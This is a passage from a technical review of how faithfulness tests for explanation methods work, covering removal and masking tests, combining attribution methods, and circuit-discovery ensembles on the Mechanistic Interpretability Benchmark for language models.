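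$$\text{SaCo} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} |w_{ij}|}, \qquad w_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_i - s_j & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -(s_i - s_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the groups in order from the highest score to the lowest. Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking them causes drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The last two groups are in the wrong order, so SaCo is $(0.3 + 0.5 - 0.2)/1.0 = 0.6$. A perfect order gives 1.

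| Dataset | Measure | TransMM | With real features | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Chest X-rays | Faithfulness correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Chest X-rays | Pixel flipping | 93.2 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| Endoscopy | Faithfulness correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| Endoscopy | Pixel flipping | 94.5 | 92.8 | 95.4 |
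| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| ImageNet | Faithfulness correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet | Pixel flipping | 8.83 | 8.52 | 9.70 |

Lower scores are better for pixel flipping, and higher scores are better for the other metrics. The real features beat TransMM in all nine comparisons, and only the pixel flipping gain on endoscopy could easily be due to chance. The gains range from 2% to 43% and, in absolute terms, are far larger than FocusViT's lead on Flowers. Shuffled features mostly did no better than TransMM, but on endoscopy they raised SaCo by 0.063, about 40% of the gain from the real features, so at least in that case a good part of the improvement does not depend on what the features mean.

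Šula also tested the two signals separately on validation images. Gates based on feature activations alone usually raised SaCo by 2% to 6%, while gates based on gradients alone mostly did no better than plain TransMM. Multiplying the two generally worked best, although gradients alone did better on SaCo for endoscopy. This is good evidence that the product adds something neither factor provides alone.

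Šula tuned the choice of layers and the strength of the gates separately for each dataset, while TransMM ran without any adjustment. The final test used different images, so the gains are not just a fit to the validation set, but someone with a new model would have to repeat the search. Šula also compared the method only with TransMM. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM matched a method very similar to TransMM, so the method should be compared with Grad-CAM before anyone can say that the features improve on the best single method.

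## How far removal tests can be trusted

Combinations of explanation methods, such as the fitted weights of Decker and colleagues and Šula's feature gates, have so far shown their clearest gains on tests that mask or blur parts of the input. These gains reflect better faithfulness only if the tests detect what drives the model's output on the unaltered input.

### Inputs unlike the training data

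A removal test assumes that the output falls because the model has lost evidence. But, as with the perturbation methods, the output may fall only because the masked input is strange.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far the altered image at each step of the deletion and insertion curves lies from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, because the insertion curve starts from an image made only of filler. Most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to that data. A high insertion score may therefore mainly mean that an explanation's top pixels quickly turn the filler back into something recognisable.

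Changing the filler doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off in which fillers that removed more information also produced stranger images. Most fillers weren't neutral, since the model confidently predicted some class for an image made entirely of filler. A generative model can paint in a realistic background, but if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the generator replaces that snow with more snow, the evidence stays in the picture and a faithful explanation gets a poor score. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image until the activations in the model's penultimate layer are close to zero, and use it as filler. This improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

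Huang and Chan corrected a related flaw in the older random removal tests for decoder-only language models, which reward methods for keeping more tokens. The corrected version raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping each of the $N$ tokens equals a set value $\pi$:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

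For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 60% of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which keep 42% and leave the order unchanged. The corrected test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and computes the area under the curve. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the correction changed the ranking of the methods (higher is better in both score columns):

| Scores | Tokens kept on average | Original keeping score | Corrected keeping score |
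|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM (attention and gradient) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

With the correction, random scores fell from second place to last, and attention replaced the fused method in first place. The comparison is fairer, but the inputs are still unrealistic because the test blanks out whole token vectors, a limit Huang and Chan acknowledge. Even after the correction, random scores averaged 0.779 on the removal version for Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of attention (0.768), value zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761). Either those three methods are bad or the test is poor at separating good explanations from bad ones, and the scores alone can't show which.

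Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that explanation methods have the same problem as removal tests. They require an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the input (agreement) and training to have covered the changed input (validity). Gradient methods fail on agreement because they measure the effect of a tiny change. A person usually wants to know the effect of removing a word, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model behaves linearly over so large a change. SHAP and occlusion do measure removal, but they fail on validity because they use inputs outside the training data.

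Merging a gradient method with a masking method doesn't give an explanation that meets both conditions. Fitting the combination weights to masked runs, as Decker and colleagues do, also makes the explanation depend on how the model reacts to blurred images.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares each method's scores with the measured effect on a language model's output of changing 116 sparse autoencoder features one at a time. These are internal features of the model, not input tokens. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effect only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.26 in the linear setting, and didn't predict its direction (−0.05). The two methods gave identical results in that setting, so averaging them could not have helped.

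Madsen and colleagues address this problem by changing how the model is trained. Masked diffusion training hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. Masked tokens are then familiar inputs. A token's attribution is the drop in the output score when a mask replaces it. Their model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

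Training on masked text helps only with models whose developers adopt it. BERT's original training did this to a limited extent, hiding about 15% of the tokens in each text. But developers usually fine-tune BERT classifiers on complete texts, and the removal tests by Eggen and colleagues masked up to half of the tokens.

### Dependence on the masking and the measure

Even a linear model has no single best explanation under removal tests. Let $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$, with the input $x = (4, 1)$. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature in turn changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second feature matters more under this test. Input times gradient gives (4, 3), which matches the zero-filling test, while the plain gradient gives (1, 3), which matches the noise test. Picard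 and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method that averages over random maskings) are optimal when the test sets features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when it adds noise.

No merged explanation can pass both tests in this example, because the tests require opposite rankings. Scaling each explanation to sum to one and then averaging the two gives (0.41, 0.59), which fails the zero-filling test.

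Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on trained networks, using 11 fillers. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed a great deal with the filler. Their ranking by insertion score was steadier, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because most of the insertion score comes from strange images.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested the same question on breast MRI scans. The researchers split 1,022 scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier processes each slice of a scan with an image transformer, then combines the slices with a second, smaller transformer. They removed patches in steps of 5%, using four kinds of masking: filling with black, filling with white, filling with the darkest value in each scan, and blocking all attention to the patch. The black and white fillings lay outside the range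 of real scan intensities. The table gives the deletion score, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients entry by entry instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Explanation | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
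| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black filling, the best method beat random scores by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did worse than random. With blocked attention, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The researchers conclude that rankings depend strongly on the masking, but the same two methods led in every column, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The masking mostly changed whether the test could separate the methods at all. The researchers prefer blocked attention because it removes the patch from the calculation entirely. That is a good reason, but a wide spread between methods doesn't by itself show that a test is valid.

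The ranking also depended on what was measured. Over the first 30% of removed patches, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117. When the maps were averaged over the three classes, both methods lost their lead and HiResCAM had the best insertion score. A claim that a combination wins should therefore be stated with the masking used, the share of the input removed and whether the explanation is for one class.

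Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, found a more stable ranking of three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Their own method beat RISE, and RISE beat integrated gradients, whether the test filled the removed parts with noise, zeros or blur. But RISE's lead over integrated gradients, measured as insertion minus deletion, was 0.128 with noise and only 0.038 with blur. A small gain from combining methods could easily disappear when the fill changes.

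### Tuning and testing on the same measure

Several combinations in the earlier experiments had weights, layers or settings chosen with a removal test, and their reported wins were on that test or a similar one. Such wins are almost guaranteed. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who trusts a measure doesn't search for the explanation that scores best on it.

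They did this for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, on a sentiment classifier built from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The search builds a ranking one word at a time, starting with the most important, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The first row of the table below shows its result.

The other columns test the searched ranking on other measures. One gives the share of words the tester must remove before the predicted class changes (lower is better). For the last three columns, Zhou and Shah trained new models on texts with planted evidence. They gave each text a random label, so its original words were useless for prediction, and then either inserted a sentence that matched the label or replaced common words according to the label (for example, every article became "a" for one label and "the" for the other). Precision is the share of planted words the explanation ranks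 at the top.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Words removed before the class changes | Precision: sentence in both classes | Precision: sentence in one class | Precision: replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
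| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The searched ranking won clearly on the measure it optimised and narrowly on the class-change measure. On two other removal measures, it was slightly or clearly behind LIME. So searching for a high score didn't produce nonsense, but most of the lead disappeared on measures the search didn't use.

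The tests with planted sentences cast more doubt on removal tests. The plain gradient scored by far the lowest of any real method on the optimised measure, yet it found planted sentences better than the searched ranking did when both classes had them. The training data is again a likely reason. If every training text contains a planted sentence, a text without one is unlike anything the model has seen, so removing the sentence tells the tester little. The searched ranking was the best of all the methods when only one class had the planted sentence, since its absence is then normal for the other class.

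An explanation method can't exploit planted evidence the way it can exploit a removal test, because it never gets the positions of the planted words. Computing a removal score requires only the model and the input, and the method has both.

Testing a method on the measures it was trained on can be criticized as circular, and success on other measures answers this criticism only to the extent that they differ from the training measures. *Learn to Rank* trains a network on insertion and deletion, and also reports a test that removes the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked regions and tracks accuracy. This test does nearly the same thing as insertion and deletion but summarizes the results differently, so success on it is little evidence against circularity.

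Møller and colleagues train a similar network and measure the smallest share of the image that must change before the predicted class does. On ResNet50, this was 17% for their method and 24% for RISE. They had also trained their network on the zero filling that this test uses. They found that its maps were more stable than the others under small input changes. This result is more independent, but a stable map is not necessarily faithful to the model.

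A method trained directly on the measure had the best average over four image models but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Its developers suggest that its network sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a heatmap without testing it on the image at hand.

Decker and colleagues' results show that tuning a combination to one measure can make it worse on others. The weights fitted for infidelity did worse on the ROAD test, and they also gave a less stable explanation than the plain average on four of the five networks in the stability experiment. Good results on a measure very different from the one used for tuning would be good evidence for a combination, but this combination didn't achieve them.

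### Giving the single method the same number of runs

Some of an ensemble's gain over a single method may come from extra computation rather than from its methods' complementary strengths. Suppose an ensemble runs integrated gradients, Grad-SHAP and SmoothGrad with 50 gradient calculations each, and fits its weights on 50 masked runs. It uses about 200 passes through the model, while Grad-CAM uses one.

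A fair test gives the single method the same budget as the ensemble. SmoothGrad can use it directly, since averaging over four times as many noisy copies halves its random error. Grad-CAM has no random error to reduce, so its extra budget has to go into masked runs, which are themselves perturbation evidence. In Decker and colleagues' procedure, the 50 maskings blur each patch ten times on average. The mean drop in the output when a patch is blurred, minus the mean drop when it is clear, gives a rough importance score for that patch with no further runs. An ensemble fitted on the 50 runs should have to beat both the map of these scores and a simple mixture of that map with the best single method. Otherwise its gain may come from the masked runs.

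Direct fitting, the other competitor for the same runs, has an exact form for infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the best possible attribution is a least-squares solution. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\big]$$

which is a regression of the output drops on the perturbations. A researcher who claims that an ensemble does better with few runs should show it by plotting both approaches against the number of runs.

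Zhou and Shah's search is a practical baseline of this kind for text. With 100 partial rankings, it took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME's 4.75 seconds. With one partial ranking, it took 0.38 seconds and scored 0.697, against LIME's 0.649. For a 19-word sentence, that version tries 190 extensions of the ranking and runs the model about 380 times, because it checks each extension both by removing words and by keeping them.

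The computation per explanation for a trained explainer depends on how many explanations the user wants, because the explainer must be trained first. Møller and colleagues' network takes 0.004 seconds per image, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE, but its training took 600,000 masked runs (ten passes over 10,000 images, with six masked versions of each). That adds 600 runs per explanation if the user wants only 1,000 explanations, and a negligible number if the user wants millions.

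### Equal scores for different explanations

A removal test can also fail to separate explanations that disagree. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time. Customers have demands and time windows, and vehicles may have limits on load and distance. Afifi explained the choices of six versions of the network with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. The removal test altered the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the network chose a different stop.

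Averaged over the six versions, the three methods' rates of changed decisions were within 0.02 of each other, but their explanations of why the network chose a stop differed. For the version with a transformer-style encoder, the gradient assigned about 60% of the importance to load and demand, while integrated gradients assigned more than 40% to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned its largest share to the network's record of the route so far.

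This is probably partly because the test alters whole customers, while the methods disagree about the customers' properties. Suppose one method gives customer A scores of 3 for its time window and 1 for its demand, and customer B scores of 1 and 0. Another gives A scores of 1 and 3, and B scores of 0 and 1. Both give A a total of 4 and B a total of 1, so the test alters the same customer for each method and produces the same result. But the first method attributes 80% of the importance to time windows, and the second attributes 80% to demand. Averaging the two would split the importance evenly and still produce the same test result, so the test couldn't show whether merging had helped.

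A finer test could separate them, for example by altering only the time windows or only the demands, but Afifi's removal test doesn't do this. Finer tests won't settle every case, because there may be several sufficient reasons for the same output. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious", either word may be enough to produce the output, so two explanations can each be right about a different word.

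Afifi also ran the test on networks with random weights. With a transformer-style encoder, altering the top customer changed 27% of the random network's decisions, compared with 47% of the trained network's. More than half of the apparent faithfulness was therefore present before training. For the two versions with graph-based encoders, random weights gave only 12% and 14%, so the same score can mean different things for different architectures.

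### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would train a model on randomly labeled text with planted evidence, as Zhou and Shah did, so that any accuracy above chance must come from the planted words. The planted evidence should also include cases where combining methods could help most, such as two words that matter only together, a word that counts against the predicted class, and a word like "not" that works by redirecting attention.

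The researchers would use one set of inputs to fix the merging rule, the weights and all other settings, and to choose the best single method. Choosing that method from the final scores would favour the single methods, because one of them would look best partly by luck. The researchers would then score the merged method and the best single method on new inputs by how well they recover the planted evidence, and on a removal test that neither had used for tuning, with several kinds of masking. Both would get the same number of model runs. The test would cover several trained copies of the model, since Afifi found that independently trained copies agreed on the most important customer only about half the time.

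None of the experiments on combinations described so far meets all these conditions. *TracLLM* comes closest for language models, because it used planted passages and compared its tool with a strong simple method, though not with equal computation. Zhou and Shah also point out that planted evidence covers only the kinds of reasoning that researchers know how to plant. Winning such a test would show that a combination can find inserted words and sentences, but concluding that it is faithful for a model trained on ordinary data would still be an extrapolation.

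## Interventions on circuits in language models

The removal tests described so far all alter the model's input. Researchers can also replace values inside the model, which gives attributions for internal components instead of words or patches. For language models, this work has a public benchmark with private test data, so researchers who combine methods can't tune them on the data that decides the final score.

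### Circuits, edges and patching

Residual connections let every attention head and feed-forward block use the output of all earlier ones. An edge links the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a subnetwork, here a set of edges, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. The most studied task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

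Activation patching measures what a single edge contributes. The experimenter runs the model on this sentence and on a contrasting one, in which a third name replaces the second "John". The experimenter then runs the original sentence again, but replaces the edge's value $e$ with its value $e'$ from the contrasting run. Let $m$ be the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The edge's effect is

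$$\Delta_e = m(x) - m(x \mid e \leftarrow e')$$

If $m$ is 3.0 in the ordinary run and 2.6 after the replacement, the effect is 0.4. A negative effect means the edge works against the right answer.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every edge, and even a small model has tens of thousands. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

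$$\Delta_e \approx (e - e')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e}$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is input times gradient applied to the difference between two internal values, so it too relies on the slope at a single point. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The two matched poorly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

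*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients, using the contrasting input as the baseline. One version of this method, EAP-IG, moves the input vectors along the path, and another moves the internal activations.

Edge pruning gives every edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1, so that the edge passes on $z e + (1-z)e'$. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while removing a set share of the edges.

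Training the masks together matters because components can stand in for each other. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when an experimenter patches them. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) reports an effect of only 0.14 from patching the primary heads, compared with 0.74 from patching the backups. Every approximation of activation patching underestimates components that have backups, so averaging several approximations cannot correct the error. Edge pruning is more likely to catch such interactions, so it will probably complement the patching methods.

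### Performing the task and matching the model

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests a method's edge scores by building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and patching everything outside each circuit. Its measure of a circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every edge patched. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 points and the fully patched model has no preference. A circuit that prefers the right name by 3 points has a faithfulness of 0.75, and one that prefers it by 6 points has a faithfulness of 1.5. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out edges that work against the right answer.

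Two measures summarise faithfulness over all sizes. If $C_p$ is the circuit with a share $p$ of the edges, they are approximately

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_p)\,dp, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |f(C_p) - 1|\,dp$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that perform the task well, and it has no upper limit. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when every circuit behaves exactly like the full model, and it penalises overshooting the model's performance as much as falling short of it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CMD when the aim is to explain everything the model does on a task, including what it does badly. CMD is therefore the relevant measure of whether an explanation reflects the model.

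The two measures usually describe different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which pushes harmful edges to the bottom, and by their absolute scores for CMD. For any one series of circuits, the definitions imply that

$$\mathrm{CMD} \ge |\mathrm{CPR} - 1|$$

A method with a CPR of 1.8 and a CMD of 0.03 must have produced two series of circuits, and the series with the high CPR has a CMD of at least 0.8.

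Both measures also give little weight to small circuits, although researchers usually want small ones. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges account for half of each score, and sizes below 10% account for only a tenth. A method whose circuits did nothing up to 2% of the edges but matched the model perfectly from 5% upward would still have a CMD of about 0.034.

### Averaging and chaining circuit methods

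The benchmark's organisers ran a public competition in 2025, and one team entered ensembles. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried three designs:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. The researchers didn't rescale the scores, because all three methods estimate the same patching effect. They also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum, but the plain average did best.
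- The sequential ensemble uses the EAP-IG scores to set the starting masks for edge pruning, which then trains for 1,000 steps. Masks have no sign, so the researchers restore the signs afterwards, either from the EAP-IG scores or from the gradient of each mask.
- The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

The baseline was EAP-IG over the inputs, the strongest overall of the three patching methods. The table gives the results on the private test set for indirect object identification ("names") and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects.

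| Method | CPR: GPT-2 Small, names | CPR: Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | CPR: Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The parallel ensemble did not improve results on average. It improved both results on the names task but fell from 1.15 to 0.79 on multiple choice, probably because the two weaker methods lowered its score. In the organisers' results for that task, plain EAP scored 0.85 and EAP-IG over the activations 0.77. The test has only 50 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. On the public test set, the parallel ensemble scored 0.99 against 1.16 for the baseline.

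Averaging three estimates of the patching effect would ideally recover the exact effect, but exact patching isn't clearly better on this benchmark. The organisers report a CPR of 2.30 for it on GPT-2 Small, above the baseline, but only 1.21 and 0.85 on the two Qwen tasks, well below it. So even an average that recovered the exact effect would not reliably beat the best of these methods.

The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three tasks, tying with the parallel ensemble on one. About three quarters of its gain over the baseline came from GPT-2 Small, as did almost all of the sequential ensemble's gain. The hybrid closely matched the sequential ensemble on GPT-2 Small and the parallel ensemble on Qwen's names task, so the extra method seems to have helped in different ways on different models.

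The hybrid ensemble only tied with the baseline on CMD. It was slightly worse on both names tasks (0.03 against 0.02, and 0.02 against 0.01) and slightly better on multiple choice (0.04 against 0.05). Mondorf and colleagues report these scores to two decimal places, so the differences are barely visible. The baseline was already close to zero, which left little room for improvement. Testing the ensemble on harder cases from the organisers' results would be more informative. For example, the same baseline has a CMD of 0.22 on science questions with Llama-3.1 8B.

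So the ensemble produced circuits that perform the task better but are no closer to the model. The rise in CPR even suggests that they are further away. By the inequality above, the baseline's high-CPR circuits were at least 0.59 away from the model on average, and the hybrid's were at least 0.83 away. Better small circuits could explain part of the higher score, but an average above 1 is only possible if some circuits overshoot the model, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

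The tuning probably contributed to this pattern. Mondorf and colleagues chose the settings for edge pruning by minimising CMD − CPR on validation data. Since CPR is around 1 to 2 and CMD around 0.03, a 5% improvement in CPR counts for more than reducing CMD to zero, so the search selected almost entirely for higher CPR. The tuning also gave the sequential and hybrid ensembles an advantage over the baseline, which had no comparable search.

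The whole experiment was also limited to small models (GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters and the Qwen model 500 million) and to three combinations of model and task. The hybrid had the higher CPR on the public test set too, at 1.76 against 1.55, but the researchers could not reproduce the baseline scores exactly and advise caution. The organisers' table seems to understate the baseline, because its EAP-IG figures match those from the public test set, while the ensembles' figures come from the private one.

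The ensemble also lacked variety. Mondorf and colleagues tried adding information flow routes, a method whose scores for the edges entering a component sum to one, but dropped it because its results were clearly weaker than the baseline's. That left edge pruning and three versions of attribution patching, which share a formula.

### Whether a chain beats its slower step

The biggest gap in the comparison is the lack of a baseline that uses edge pruning on its own. The sequential ensemble beat EAP-IG, but EAP-IG is the ensemble's fast first step, and edge pruning with ordinary starting masks might have scored just as well. Without that baseline, the results can't show that the ensemble beats the best single method.

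Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, did include it, for a similar chain. They use EAP to discard the least promising edges and then apply edge pruning to the rest. On the names task with GPT-2 Small, with each method removing about 94% of the edges, they found:

| Method | Accuracy | Preference for the right name | Seconds |
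|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Chain | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The chain did much better than EAP and slightly worse than edge pruning alone, but it took 46% less time than edge pruning. The time saved could matter for larger models, although Gu and colleagues tested only this one model and task.

Their example shows how a chain can avoid the faults of its first step. Some heads in GPT-2 Small help by stopping other heads from repeating the subject's name. EAP gives these heads low scores and drops some of them when it has to remove most of the edges. In the chain, EAP removes only the edges with very low scores, so edge pruning can still evaluate these heads together with the others. The threshold matters because the second step can't recover edges that the first has discarded. Mondorf's sequential ensemble avoids this risk because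 its scores only set the starting masks.

An earlier chain lacked the same baseline. Syed and colleagues ran EAP and then ACDC, an older algorithm that removes edges one at a time by activation patching. The chain was better than EAP at recovering a circuit that researchers had found by hand. But their plots compared the chain only with EAP, and ACDC alone, with a suitable measure of output change, had already beaten EAP on that task.

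### Filtering unstable edges

Nikankin and colleagues kept a single method, EAP-IG, and changed how they select edges from its scores. An edge's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others. Across ten samples of the data, the score changed sign for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 Small on the names task and 6.5% in Qwen on multiple choice.

Their filter draws $\tau = 10$ resampled datasets and computes each edge's score on each one. It then keeps the edge only if the whole interval

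$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lies on one side of a threshold, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. The filter is more lenient than it looks. The spread between resampled datasets already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ makes the interval about three times too narrow.

The table shows the filter's effect on validation data, where the science questions come from the easy part of the ARC dataset.

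| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
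| Gemma-2 2B, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR rose in all six cases, while CMD got worse in four, including every case with the two small models that Mondorf's team used. The filter shows the same split as the ensembles, but more strongly. For CMD, Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a different rule, which fills a fixed share of the circuit with the best positive edges and chooses the rest by absolute score. They combined it with integer programming, which searches for the set of edges with the highest total score instead of adding edges greedily. On the public test set, the combination lowered CMD in four of six cases, but by at most 0.003.

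On the private test set, their entry had CPRs of 1.89, 1.71 and 1.04 on the three tasks that the ensembles also covered, compared with 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19 for the hybrid. Its CMDs were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08, so it was closer to the model than the hybrid was on both names tasks and farther away on multiple choice. Arad and colleagues concluded that the best method depended on the measure. They did not compare running times, which would probably favour the filter over ensembles that include edge pruning.

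A third entry, which scores whole paths through the model instead of edges, had a CPR of 2.24 on GPT-2 Small but only 0.35 on the names task with Qwen. Gains on GPT-2 Small alone, including most of the sequential ensemble's, are therefore weak evidence about other models.

### Single methods since the competition

In 2026, new single methods outperformed the ones that Mondorf's team had combined. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses second derivatives to correct for the curvature that makes attribution patching inaccurate. The corrected method had both a higher CPR and a lower CMD than EAP and EAP-IG in five of six settings on the benchmark. The exception was the names task on Gemma-2 2B. These gains on both measures are better evidence of faithfulness than the ensembles provided.

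Explanation methods can also be fused. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the formulas of EAP and EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a signal from relevance propagation, and reports that this works well for edges between large components. The scores it compares against for the older methods come from the benchmark's original results.

By September 2026, a single method, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), also led the benchmark's official leaderboard. It trains one score per edge. Each training step picks a random circuit size, patches the edges with the lowest scores and adjusts all the scores so that the model still gives the right answer. Because the size keeps changing, the scores give one ranking that works for circuits of every size. The method's average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. These averages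 cover more models and tasks than the three the ensembles entered, so they aren't comparable with the hybrid's 1.83.

The method is closely related mathematically to the sequential ensemble. Arora and colleagues prove that, in expectation, a single step of plain gradient training gives the same scores as a form of integrated gradients. Further training refines those scores, much as edge pruning refines the EAP-IG scores in the ensemble, but it needs no second method or conversion between scales.

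The lead calls for the same caution as the hybrid's. Arora and colleagues train the scores to maximise the preference for the right answer, which CPR rewards, and they list overshoot and the weight it gives large circuits as flaws of the measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the released circuits on all twelve combinations of model and task, using whole components instead of edges, and found that most of the CPR lead over their own method came from overshoot. Their figures imply an average CMD (lower is better) of about 0.92 for the leaderboard's leader and 0.24 for their method. Random scores get roughly 0.7 in the competition's edge-level results, so the leader did worse than random scores on this measure.

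The leader's ranking still has some value despite overshoot. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight, and the leader's circuits still beat theirs on it. But when they patched the circuit itself instead of everything outside it, patching their own circuits did more damage to the task and less to other tasks than patching the leader's. A circuit that can perform a task is not always the one the full model depends on, because backups can take over.

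Both checks would be useful for the ensembles. Capping faithfulness at 1 would show how much of the rise from 1.59 to 1.83 is overshoot, and patching the circuit itself would show whether the hybrid found components that the model needs. Both require only another evaluation of the edge scores that Mondorf's team has already computed.

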